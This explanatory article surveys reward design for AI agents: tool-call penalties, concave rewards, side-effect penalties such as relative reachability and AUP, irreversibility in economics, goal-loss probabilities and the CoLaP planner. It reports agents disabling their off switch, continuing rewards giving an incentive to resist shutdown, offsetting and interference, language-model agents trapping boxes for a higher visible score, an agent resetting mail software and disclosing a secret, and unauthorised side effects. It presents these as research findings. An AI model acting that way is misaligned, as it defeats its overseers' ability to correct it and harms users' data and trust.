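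The model had learned to search when it saw the web-index label. On a set of school mathematics problems, its search rate was 0.9% without the label and 40.1% with it. The model formed this habit only when at least 80% of the training questions with the label were factual. Similar labels for code had little effect, probably because the model made little progress on mathematics and so had no reliable habit of using code that a label could trigger.

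To remove the habit, the team had a second model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every call. The judge counted a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer the question correctly without that tool. The reward became

reward = *r* − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

The rate of searches on marked problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy on them rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

With a penalty of 0.5 per unnecessary call, the rewards depend heavily on the judge. If it marked every call in the worked example unnecessary, the four rewards would be 1, 0, −1 and 0, and a right answer after four calls would score below a wrong guess. If it marked every call necessary, there would be no penalty. The "competent model" standard may also penalize a small model for using code to do arithmetic that it can't do unaided but a larger model can.

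The results for the penalized agent cover only mathematics problems, where it almost stopped searching even without the marker. They don't show whether it still searched for facts it didn't know. The team also trained each version only once, so some of the accuracy gain could be due to chance.

A developer can instead decide before training which questions need a tool. *R²* (2026) does this for visual tools and questions about images. It applies a basic penalty to every call on questions that don't need a tool, and on any question it also penalizes calls that the answer hardly depended on. This reduced calls by 12% compared with ordinary GRPO, at similar accuracy. Sorting the questions once should take less work than judging every call, but the labels can go out of date as the model learns to answer more questions unaided.

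### Rewards with diminishing returns

All these schemes start from a reward based on whether the answer is right. In many tasks, the reward depends instead on quantity, such as the number of relevant facts in a report. A linear reward increases by the same amount for every fact, so an agent has a reason to keep searching as long as it finds anything. A concave reward increases by less with each additional fact.

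For example, suppose every search finds one new fact and carries a penalty of 0.25. The linear reward is the number of facts found, and the concave reward is the natural logarithm of one plus that number.

| Fact | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward adds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concave reward adds | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

With the concave reward, the agent should stop after three searches because the fourth adds less than the charge for it, but with the linear reward it should keep searching as long as facts remain. When to stop also depends on how the charge changes from call to call. When the record is zero calls and *c* is 4, OTC takes 0.16 off the reward for the second call but only 0.09 for the fourth, so the charge shrinks as further calls usually become less useful.

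Concave rewards matter more when an agent has several goals. If the reward is the sum of two quantities, an agent loses nothing by ignoring one and piling up the other. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep such goals in balance. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple tasks lasting 100 steps, with feedback on each goal along the way. In one task, the models collected two resources, each with diminishing returns.

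In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its ten units per step fairly evenly between two resources. From the eleventh step, it put all ten into the first, and it ended with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. A linear reward would be 1,230, the same as for an even split of 615 each. A reward that added the logarithms of the two totals would be 12.0 for the actual result and 12.8 for the even split. By the end, one more unit of the second resource would have added seven times as much to this logarithmic reward as one more unit of the first. Telling the models to balance the two resources improved their results, but some runs still failed.

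Other tasks used bounded goals, where an agent can overshoot the target. A suitable reward peaks at the target and falls on both sides, for example −(level − target)². Both models usually managed one bounded goal well but had trouble with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both levels near their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 too high. In another, it raised the amount it added from 15 to 325 in steps of five and finished 10,978 above the target.

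Pihlakas and Kuriakose present these runs as examples and don't report how often such failures happened. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The steadily growing additions look as if the model was continuing the pattern of its earlier actions rather than following the goal, which the researchers suggest as one explanation. Another is that developers may train models on plain sums of several rewards, which would favor pursuing a single goal. The researchers propose training with concave rewards instead, so that balancing the goals becomes the best strategy, but they have not tested this. The goals in their tasks already had diminishing returns or fixed targets, and the models drifted away from them anyway, so describing such goals to an agent is probably not enough.

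## Penalising actions that remove future options

Penalising tool calls can reduce waste, but it does little to prevent damage. A developer could add a penalty for each harmful action, but would have to think of them all in advance. Someone who programs a robot to carry a box across a room may not think to mention the vase in its path. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind, Oregon State University and UC Berkeley developed penalties that don't require a list of harmful actions. These penalties are based on how much an action changes what the agent could do afterwards. Breaking the vase rules out every later task that needs it, so the agent is discouraged from breaking it even if the developer never thought of vases.

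At each step, the agent's reward becomes

reward = task reward − β × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

where *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures the difference between them, and β is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated the measure and the baseline as separate choices and showed that a poor choice of either one leads to bad behavior.

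### Two measures of lost options

The simplest measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. But it gives every irreversible action the same maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one of a hundred vases receives no further penalty for breaking the rest.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

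*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state *x* in S. R(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. It equals γ<sup>*n*</sup> if the quickest route takes *n* steps, where γ is a discount factor, and 0 if there is no route. With γ = 1, R is 1 for every reachable state, however far away. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count.

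Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the agent's ability to achieve goals rather than reach states. Their method, AUP for short, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which represent goals other than the task and can be random. For an action *a* in state *s*,

penalty = Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

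scale = Σ Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)

reward = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty / scale

Here *s* is the state before the action, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and R(*s*, *a*) is the task reward. Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could still collect from auxiliary function *i* if it took action *a* now. The sums run over all the auxiliary functions, and λ is the weight. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses.

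### A box in a corridor

An agent stands on the first square of a corridor four squares long, with a box on the second. It can push the box but can't pull it or get past it. The agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing on the second square, which takes one push, or 1.2 for finishing on the third, which takes two pushes and leaves the box stuck at the far end.

At the start, the agent can reach all six possible arrangements of agent and box. One push makes one arrangement unreachable, and a second makes two more unreachable. With γ = 1, the relative reachability penalty is therefore 1/6 after one push and 3/6 after two.

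In this example, AUP's three auxiliary goals are to have the box on the second, third or fourth square. Each goal is worth 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> if it needs *n* more pushes, and 0 if it is impossible.

| | Box on 2nd square | Box on 3rd square | Box on 4th square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pushing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.71 |
| After one push | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| After two pushes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

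The first push changes the three values by 1, 0.1 and 0.09, so the penalty is 1.19 / 2.71 = 0.44. The second changes them by 0, 1 and 0.1, so the penalty is 1.1 / 1.9 = 0.58. The next table shows the task reward minus the penalties, with both weights set to 1.

| Penalty | One push | Two pushes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Start no longer reachable | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Relative reachability | 0.83 | 0.70 |
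| AUP | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Relative reachability and AUP both favor a single push, but the penalty for making the starting state unreachable does not, because it reaches its maximum after one push.

### Choosing a baseline

In the corridor, nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The choice of baseline matters much more when other things change too, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with two conveyor belts.

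The first belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who eats it. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square. But if the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a lost option, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference. It doesn't happen if the baseline is how the world would be had the agent done nothing from the start, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too.

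On the second belt, the agent earns a reward for removing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end and break. Saving the vase departs from the inaction baseline, in which it breaks, and so lowers the reward at every later step. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoided offsetting because saving a vase makes nothing impossible. With γ = 0.99, states that merely took longer to reach also counted toward the penalty, and the agent put the vase back.

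A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then lets it break |
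| Inaction from the last step | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

Stepwise inaction has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it reaches the ground, it will break whether or not the agent acts. The usual remedy is to simulate the agent doing nothing further, once after its latest action and once without that action, and compare the results.

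Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this remedy is incomplete. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The simulation predicts the breakage, so the agent is penalised for opening the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Measuring against inaction from the start does give the agent a reason to close it, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed home.

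So an agent should undo some of its effects and leave others alone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, say the choice depends on whether the effect is the purpose of the task, like the saved vase, or only a means to it, like the open door. None of the three baselines makes this distinction. The 2020 paper suggests comparing with inaction from the start and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

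Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. A penalty that compares outcomes with doing nothing wouldn't discourage a driving agent from spilling coffee, because a spill is no loss compared with a crash.

### Tests in small grid worlds

The 2018 experiments also included a level in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one pushes it aside. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and a hidden score measured whether they behaved as the designers wanted, from 0 for the unsafe path to 1 for the safe one. Agents with no penalty scored 0. Agents penalised for losing the way back to the baseline state also scored 0, because even the safe push leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box and can't be reversed. Agents penalised using relative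 reachability or the attainable-utility measure scored close to 1 with every baseline.

For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A developer who doesn't know the safe behavior in advance couldn't do this, so the results show that a good weight existed in these levels, but not that anyone could have found it without the hidden score.

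Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five levels. In the table, "yes" means that the agent behaved as intended.

| | Doesn't corner a crate | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves its off switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Doesn't block a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, one step ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
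| AUP, with simulation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

AUP penalizes gains because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue more goals than one that is about to shut down, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage disabling it. The agent also has to look far enough ahead. It had two steps in which to disable the switch, so it could do nothing on the first step and still keep almost all its ability to pursue goals. In an example from the paper, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would give about 250. The version that simulated nine steps left the switch alone.

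Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five levels if it used stepwise inaction and penalized gains. If so, AUP's advantage here came from those two choices rather than from using goals instead of states. More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals were random. The researchers normally used 30, but five were enough to protect the crate, probably because a cornered crate gets in the way of many goals.

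### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper derives a similar incentive from a simple assumption: after the current task, somebody may ask the agent to do another one in the same place. It adds a bonus for being able to do so. In a world without chance events, the bonus is

β × D × Σ F(*i*) × γ<sup>max(*n*, *n*′)</sup>

Each possible future task *i* is to reach a particular state, and F(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next. The sum runs over all such tasks. The agent would need *n* steps to do the task from its present state and *n*′ steps from the baseline state, which is the state it would be in if it had done nothing from the start. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

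The bonus depends on the larger of *n* and *n*′, so the agent gains nothing by making future tasks easier than they would have been by default. If a task would take five steps by default, the bonus falls when the agent's actions raise this to eight, but stays the same when they lower it to three. A task that needs the sushi is impossible by default because the sushi gets eaten, so it adds nothing to the bonus whether or not the agent takes the dish.

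The paper also formally defines interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the bonus left, any behavior earns more than the baseline behavior. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the filter rules this out when nothing happens by chance, and in that case the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They didn't settle what to do in a world with chance events, such as a visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten.

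The table shows interference per attempt on the sushi belt and side effects per attempt in the other levels. The vase in this test stands in the agent's path. In the last two columns, the agent has to collect coins without trapping boxes against walls.

| Extra reward | Sushi belt | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
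| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, filter, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network's approximation still worked, but about a third of the side effects remained. For the exact calculation, the researchers set β to the highest value that still let the agent earn the full reward on its task. This method is more realistic than the tuning in the 2018 study because it requires no knowledge of the safe behavior.

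### A larger game

These levels have so few states that a program can list them all. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. An agent earns reward for building or removing patterns, but damaging the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't change its reward. The game has billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread.

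*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP there with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number. That number had no obvious meaning, but it became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from different states, then trained on the task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps. On one task, the researchers added a million steps for all agents.

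The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP to PPO trained only on the task reward.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
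| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

Agents trained with a cruder penalty, which counts every cell that differs from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. AUP's advantage was clearest when new cells appeared at random, because agents with the cruder penalty then usually earned no reward.

In a second set of runs on the first task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, instead of 28%. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, but in a separate experiment AUP also reduced side effects when every attempt used a new level. Adding more auxiliary rewards made the results worse, unlike in the small grid worlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

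### Language-model agents

Few researchers have tested these penalties on language-model agents. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the level with the box and the corner, with no penalty for lost options. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not describe the goal. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the safe path in this level earns 43 points on both the visible and the hidden score, while the short path earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones. The four models' hidden scores were on average 6 to 10 points below their visible ones, which suggests that they trapped the box in most runs.

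The closest thing to a test of AUP itself comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates the possible moves in a text adventure game. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, score each move on qualities such as honesty and fairness. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from those of the most cautious move:

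penalty = Σ |q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|

where q<sub>i</sub> is the score from copy *i* and *a*<sub>0</sub> is the cautious move. This has the same form as the AUP penalty, but it replaces the value of future options with the smaller model's opinions.

The system also adjusts the weight as it goes:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is the number of avoidable ethical violations in the last move, α is the violation rate the developer will accept, and η scales each adjustment to λ. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each move without a violation lowers it by 0.01, so λ settles at a value where about one move in ten is a violation. The figures below come from ten runs of 100 moves in one game.

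| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious move | 0% | 35.0 |

The system came close to its targets, and with a 15% target the agent lost no reward. In a second test, on code, the rate of harmful changes also stayed near the target, though the agent solved fewer problems than it did without restrictions. But λ rises only after harm has happened, and for an action like wiping a database, one mistake may be too many. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to rare catastrophes.

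Other recent work measures side effects without penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs across 201 office tasks and 11 frontier models, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) presents tasks in which reading something can prevent the agent from making a change it needs to make later. A penalty limited to deletions and edits would miss this effect.

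### Objections and replies

Some tasks require irreversible change. An omelette requires broken eggs, and a customer may ask a company to erase her data. The penalty is only one term in the reward, so the reward for a valuable task can outweigh it. The penalty also grows with the size of the effect, so an agent that has broken two eggs still has a reason not to start a fire. In the coin levels, agents collected coins that then disappeared for good, yet avoided trapping the boxes. But the penalty also applies to the change the user wants, and AUP penalises even improvements. Lindner and colleagues argue that the size of an effect is not enough to tell good effects from bad ones, so the designer still has to specify something about what is valuable.

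The penalty is also hard to compute. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means a million pairs for a world with a thousand states and at least 10<sup>18</sup> for SafeLife. Sampling helps, and the future-task agents used only ten tasks at a time. AUP worked in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, though its training took about a third more computing time than PPO. Some researchers instead train a model to estimate whether an action can be undone. For agents on the open internet, the harder problem may be that they can't see the whole state, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues. Ash, the agent that reset its mail software, was wrong about what the command would delete, so any penalty it calculated would have been based on the same mistake.

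The developer must also choose the weight. In the corridor, an agent using relative reachability pushes once if β is between 0.6 and 6, pushes twice if β is lower, and stays where it is if β is higher. In SafeLife, AUP agents stopped moving when λ was too high. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does useful work, which requires a safe place to experiment. Lindner and colleagues doubt that a suitable weight always exists. In a chaotic world, even an ordinary action changes a lot, so a weight high enough to prevent harm may prevent the agent from doing anything.

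Harms that leave the agent's options intact are harder to address. Ash's reset would have drawn a large AUP penalty if the auxiliary goals had included reading and sending mail. But when Ash revealed that a secret existed, it lost none of its abilities, so the penalty with the same goals would have been about zero. Relative reachability would in principle register the disclosure, because nobody can make people forget what they have read, but it would register every harmless message for the same reason. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. A developer could also add confidentiality as an auxiliary goal, but would have to think of it beforehand.

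## Planning around actions that cannot be undone

Developers have had to find the weight for a penalty on lost options by trial and error. In the 1970s, economists worked out how large the penalty should be in a simpler case, in which the decision-maker can learn more before acting. In that case the probabilities and payoffs determine the penalty, so nobody has to choose a weight.

### The value of waiting

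Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 10, and the agent can't undo it. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

The agent could instead spend 1 to find out which outcome it would get, and act only if the news is good. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

The agent should therefore wait, even though acting now has a positive expected value. The first sum includes the expected loss of 4 but omits the value of being able to decline later. Waiting keeps that option, which avoids the loss of 4 but gives up 1, so the expected value of waiting is 3 higher.

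Now suppose that the agent can undo the action for a fee *r* as soon as it sees the result, and that undoing it cancels the whole loss. Acting now is then worth 6 − 0.4*r*, which is better than waiting if *r* is below 2.5. With the same odds and stakes, the agent should act immediately if the fee is 1 and wait if it is 5.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for land. In the version that Graham-Tomasi (1985) sets out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, an owner can develop a tract now or later but can never restore it. Let V be the immediate gain from developing now instead of later. An owner who expects development to be worthwhile later, and who ignores the chance to learn more, should develop now whenever V is above zero. If the owner will learn the land's natural value before the second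 decision, the condition becomes

V > γ × *p* × (P − D)

Here *p* is the probability that the land proves more valuable undeveloped, in which case it will be worth P undeveloped and D developed. The factor γ discounts these later values. In the example above, acting now saves the fee of 1, but the right-hand side is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should wait.

Graham-Tomasi treats the right-hand side as a tax on developing early. It equals the expected loss in cases where the owner would reverse the decision if they could. The owner in this model is risk-neutral, so the tax doesn't come from risk aversion. In the same year, Claude Henry described a similar reduction in the value of development and called it the "irreversibility effect".

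The tax is smaller when the information is unreliable. In the example, a check that costs 1 is worth making only if it is right more than 70% of the time. Waiting must also keep both choices open, and it doesn't if a cheap fare expires tonight.

The owner may also be able to develop only part of the land. Graham-Tomasi shows that if each additional part adds less benefit, an owner who expects to learn more never develops more at first than an owner who doesn't, and usually develops less. An agent with a message for 1,000 customers could likewise send it to 20 first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

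### Losing the goal partway through a task

In *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, Wang (2026) analyzes "goal loss", which happens when an action makes a reachable goal unreachable. This is narrower than irreversibility, because deleting a file that the task doesn't need is irreversible but leaves the goal reachable. Ash's reset was a goal loss because the agent's task was to delete an email, and after the reset it could no longer reach the mailbox.

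Suppose a task has L steps, which the agent must complete in order. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, loses the goal with probability *g*, and otherwise changes nothing, so the agent can try again. Let *s* be the chance of eventually completing the step. The agent either succeeds immediately or ends up back where it started, so

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *g*) × *s*

which gives

*s* = *p* / (*p* + *g*)

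The chance of finishing the whole task is therefore

(*p* / (*p* + *g*))<sup>L</sup>

This matches Wang's formula for steps with equal probabilities. With 50 steps, *p* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.01, the chance of completing each step is 0.9 / 0.91, or 98.9%, and the chance of finishing all 50 is 57.6%. As a rough check, a successful run takes about 55 attempts, each with a 99% chance of not losing the goal. 0.99<sup>55</sup> is also about 0.58.

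The table shows how the result changes with *p* and *g*. The last column is the average number of attempts before the agent finishes or loses the goal.

| Progress per attempt | Goal loss per attempt | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 37.2% | 62.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 57.6% | 42.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 60.5% | 39.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.001 | 94.6% | 54.0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 100% | 55.6 |

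Cutting goal loss to a tenth improves the chance of finishing by 37 percentage points, compared with only 3 for raising the success rate from 90% to 99%. Runs are shorter on average when goal loss is possible, because failed runs end early, so a low number of calls doesn't necessarily mean an agent is efficient.

A larger budget doesn't raise these figures, because the formula already allows unlimited attempts. Retrying helps after a failure that changed nothing, but each retry carries the same risk of goal loss, and after a goal loss no retry can succeed. Wang also proves that if every route to the goal includes at least *m* actions that each have a chance of at least *g* of losing the goal, no strategy can succeed more often than (1 − *g*)<sup>*m*</sup>, whatever the agent's budget. For 50 such actions at 1% each, the limit is 60.5%.

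An agent that runs indefinitely with the same nonzero risk of losing its goal at every step will eventually lose it. The agent has a chance of never losing the goal only if the risks of all its future steps add up to a finite total. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves at every step, the agent has about a 98% chance of never losing the goal.

An agent that can restore its files from a backup hasn't lost the goal. If backups turned nine in ten goal losses into retries, *g* would fall to 0.001 and the chance of finishing would rise to 94.6%. The formula assumes that the probabilities are known and that attempts at a step are independent. Wang leaves open how an agent could estimate these probabilities, and notes that an outside observer may be unable to tell whether a call made progress or lost the goal.

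An agent can also improve its chances by choosing a route with fewer risky actions, but it must first learn which actions those are.

### Learning what the agent can't reverse

In early work, robots and game-playing agents learned to recognize irreversible actions from experience. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2017) trains a second policy to return the agent to its starting state. If that policy is unlikely to succeed after a proposed action, the agent stops and goes back. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) instead trains a network to tell which of two observations came first. If observations of a whole vase always come before observations of a broken one, breaking the vase is probably irreversible. Order can be misleading, though, because an agent may always do two things in the same order out of habit.

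*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) presents CoLaP, a planner that also learns irreversibility from recorded experience and uses it to compare whole plans. Its world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, works with camera images that have each been compressed into a list of 192 numbers. An ordinary planner of this kind tries hundreds of action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted end is closest to an image of the goal.

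In the main example, a patch of ice lies on the direct route to the goal. This route takes 10 time steps if the ice holds, but half the time the agent falls through and stays stuck until the attempt ends at step 50. The direct route therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, while a detour around the ice takes 20.

### How an average hides a fall

The ordinary planner crosses the ice because of how its world model was trained. A network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose one number in the state description is 1 after a safe crossing and 0 after a fall. The model predicts 0.5, which matches neither outcome, and the planner scores that predicted state as if it were the only possible outcome.

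Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no planner that has only the average can recover from this. In a second, hypothetical world, the ice never breaks and every crossing passes through the halfway state. The model makes the same predictions in both worlds, so the planner has to act the same way in both. Crossing loses 10 steps on average in the dangerous world, and taking the detour loses 10 steps in the safe one. Searching through more plans doesn't help, because the planner evaluates every plan with the same predictions.

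CoLaP also averages, but only after it has generated eight separate futures for each plan and scored each one. If four of the direct route's eight futures end in a fall, the route scores 30 and the planner takes the detour.

To generate different futures, a small network called the sampler adds random variation to the model's prediction. Its training minimizes

average distance from samples to the real outcome − ½ × average distance between samples

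The first term pulls the samples toward what happened, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. The expected score is lowest only when the samples follow the true distribution of outcomes. The sampler learns from 5,000 recordings left out of the world model's training data, because a world model can memorize the outcomes it was trained on, which would make its errors look too small and hide some of the risk.

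### Time to the goal instead of distance

Even with separate futures, a planner that measures distance to the goal can prefer a fall, because a fallen agent may lie close to the goal. CoLaP instead estimates how many steps the agent still needs, and this estimate must allow the way back from a state to take more steps than the way there. Falling takes one step, so if returning also counted as one step, a fallen agent would seem at most one step worse off than before.

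CoLaP learns these times without any labels for failures. Training pushes apart the descriptions of randomly chosen images, but keeps the descriptions of images one step apart within a distance of 1. The distance between two states therefore can't exceed the number of steps in any recorded route from one to the other. No recorded route leads out of a fall, so training pushes the distance from a fall to recovery toward a soft cap of 50 steps.

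The method treats an action as irreversible if no recording shows the agent reversing it. This mislabels actions that the agent could have reversed but never tried to, so the recordings need to include successful recoveries where recovery is possible.

CoLaP can also change its plan after seeing what happens. In another example, two doors lead to the goal and one is locked at random. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while checking a switch that shows which door is locked brings the total to 12. A planner with one fixed sequence of actions gains nothing from the switch because it can't act on the result. CoLaP keeps an alternative continuation for each plan, divides the eight futures into two groups by how they would look after one or two steps, and picks the better continuation for each group. This helps only if the agent gets the information before the irreversible event, so a second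 plan is no use to an agent that learns the ice is weak by falling through it.

### Results on nine tasks

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP in simulations of a moving point, a robot arm and two kinds of object handling. Seven of the nine tasks contained a hazard that made success impossible about half the time on a typical crossing. The table shows success rates over 200 attempts per task. The second column shows results for a method that scores a single predicted future by time to the goal. The third shows results for a policy that learned directly from the recordings and doesn't plan.

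| Task | Original planner | One future, time to goal | Learned policy | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 75.0% | 77.5% | 67.0% | 99.5% |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0% | 57.5% | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| Arm, narrow danger zone | 60.5% | 67.5% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| Arm, wide danger zone | 57.0% | 69.0% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Locked door (no hazard) | 0.0% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| Random pushes (no hazard) | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
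| Block that can fall into a pit | 37.5% | 14.5% | 31.0% | 13.5% |
| Pusher that can fall into a pit | 46.0% | 36.0% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Cube that can fall into a hole | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 0.5% |
| Average | 45.4% | 53.6% | 56.9% | 66.8% |

CoLaP did best or tied for best on the first six tasks. It did badly on tasks that involved handling objects, mostly for reasons unrelated to the hazards. With the hole switched off, the planner with one future still never placed the cube correctly, because the world model's description barely changed when the cube moved. In the block-and-pit task, the safe route was too long for a planner that looks only five steps ahead. The original planner pushed the block straight across the pit and succeeded more often than CoLaP.

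Each part's contribution is clearest on the first four tasks, which the agent almost always solves with a single predicted future when the hazard is off.

| | Distance to goal | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| One future | 55.4% | 67.9% |
| Eight futures | 61.9% | 88.9% |
| Eight futures and alternative plans | 63.4% | 91.4% |

The sampled futures and the time estimate help far more together than separately. Sampling reveals the falls, but a planner that measures distance doesn't penalize them enough. Success with eight sampled futures dropped from 88.9% to 61.1% when the planner used a time estimate that was the same in both directions.

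The alternative plans add only 2.5 points on these four tasks. Chowdhury and colleagues report that CoLaP leads the version without them by 6.8 points over all nine tasks. But that version's figures for these four tasks are identical to the ones they report elsewhere for 32 futures, which did worse than eight. Using the results for eight futures would reduce the lead to about 3 points. Alternative plans help more when the agent can learn something in time to act on it. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, they raised success on the locked-door task from 59% to 87%.

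To check whether CoLaP did better simply because it used more computation, the researchers gave the planner with one future about 20 times as many candidate plans, so that both took equally long. On the four tasks tested, the one-future planner's average rose from 59.6% to 61.8%, while CoLaP reached 81.4%. This fits the proof that a larger search can't recover information lost by averaging.

### What the method needs

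CoLaP learned about danger from thousands of recordings, many of which ended in failure. In the task with the wide danger zone, the arm broke in 21.6% of the recordings. Breaking a simulated arm does no harm, but nobody would let an agent wipe real databases to collect such data. CoLaP's training also used the simulator's record of the agent's position to find moments when a random event could happen next, and half of the sampler's training focused on those moments. Outside a simulator, developers would need another way to find them.

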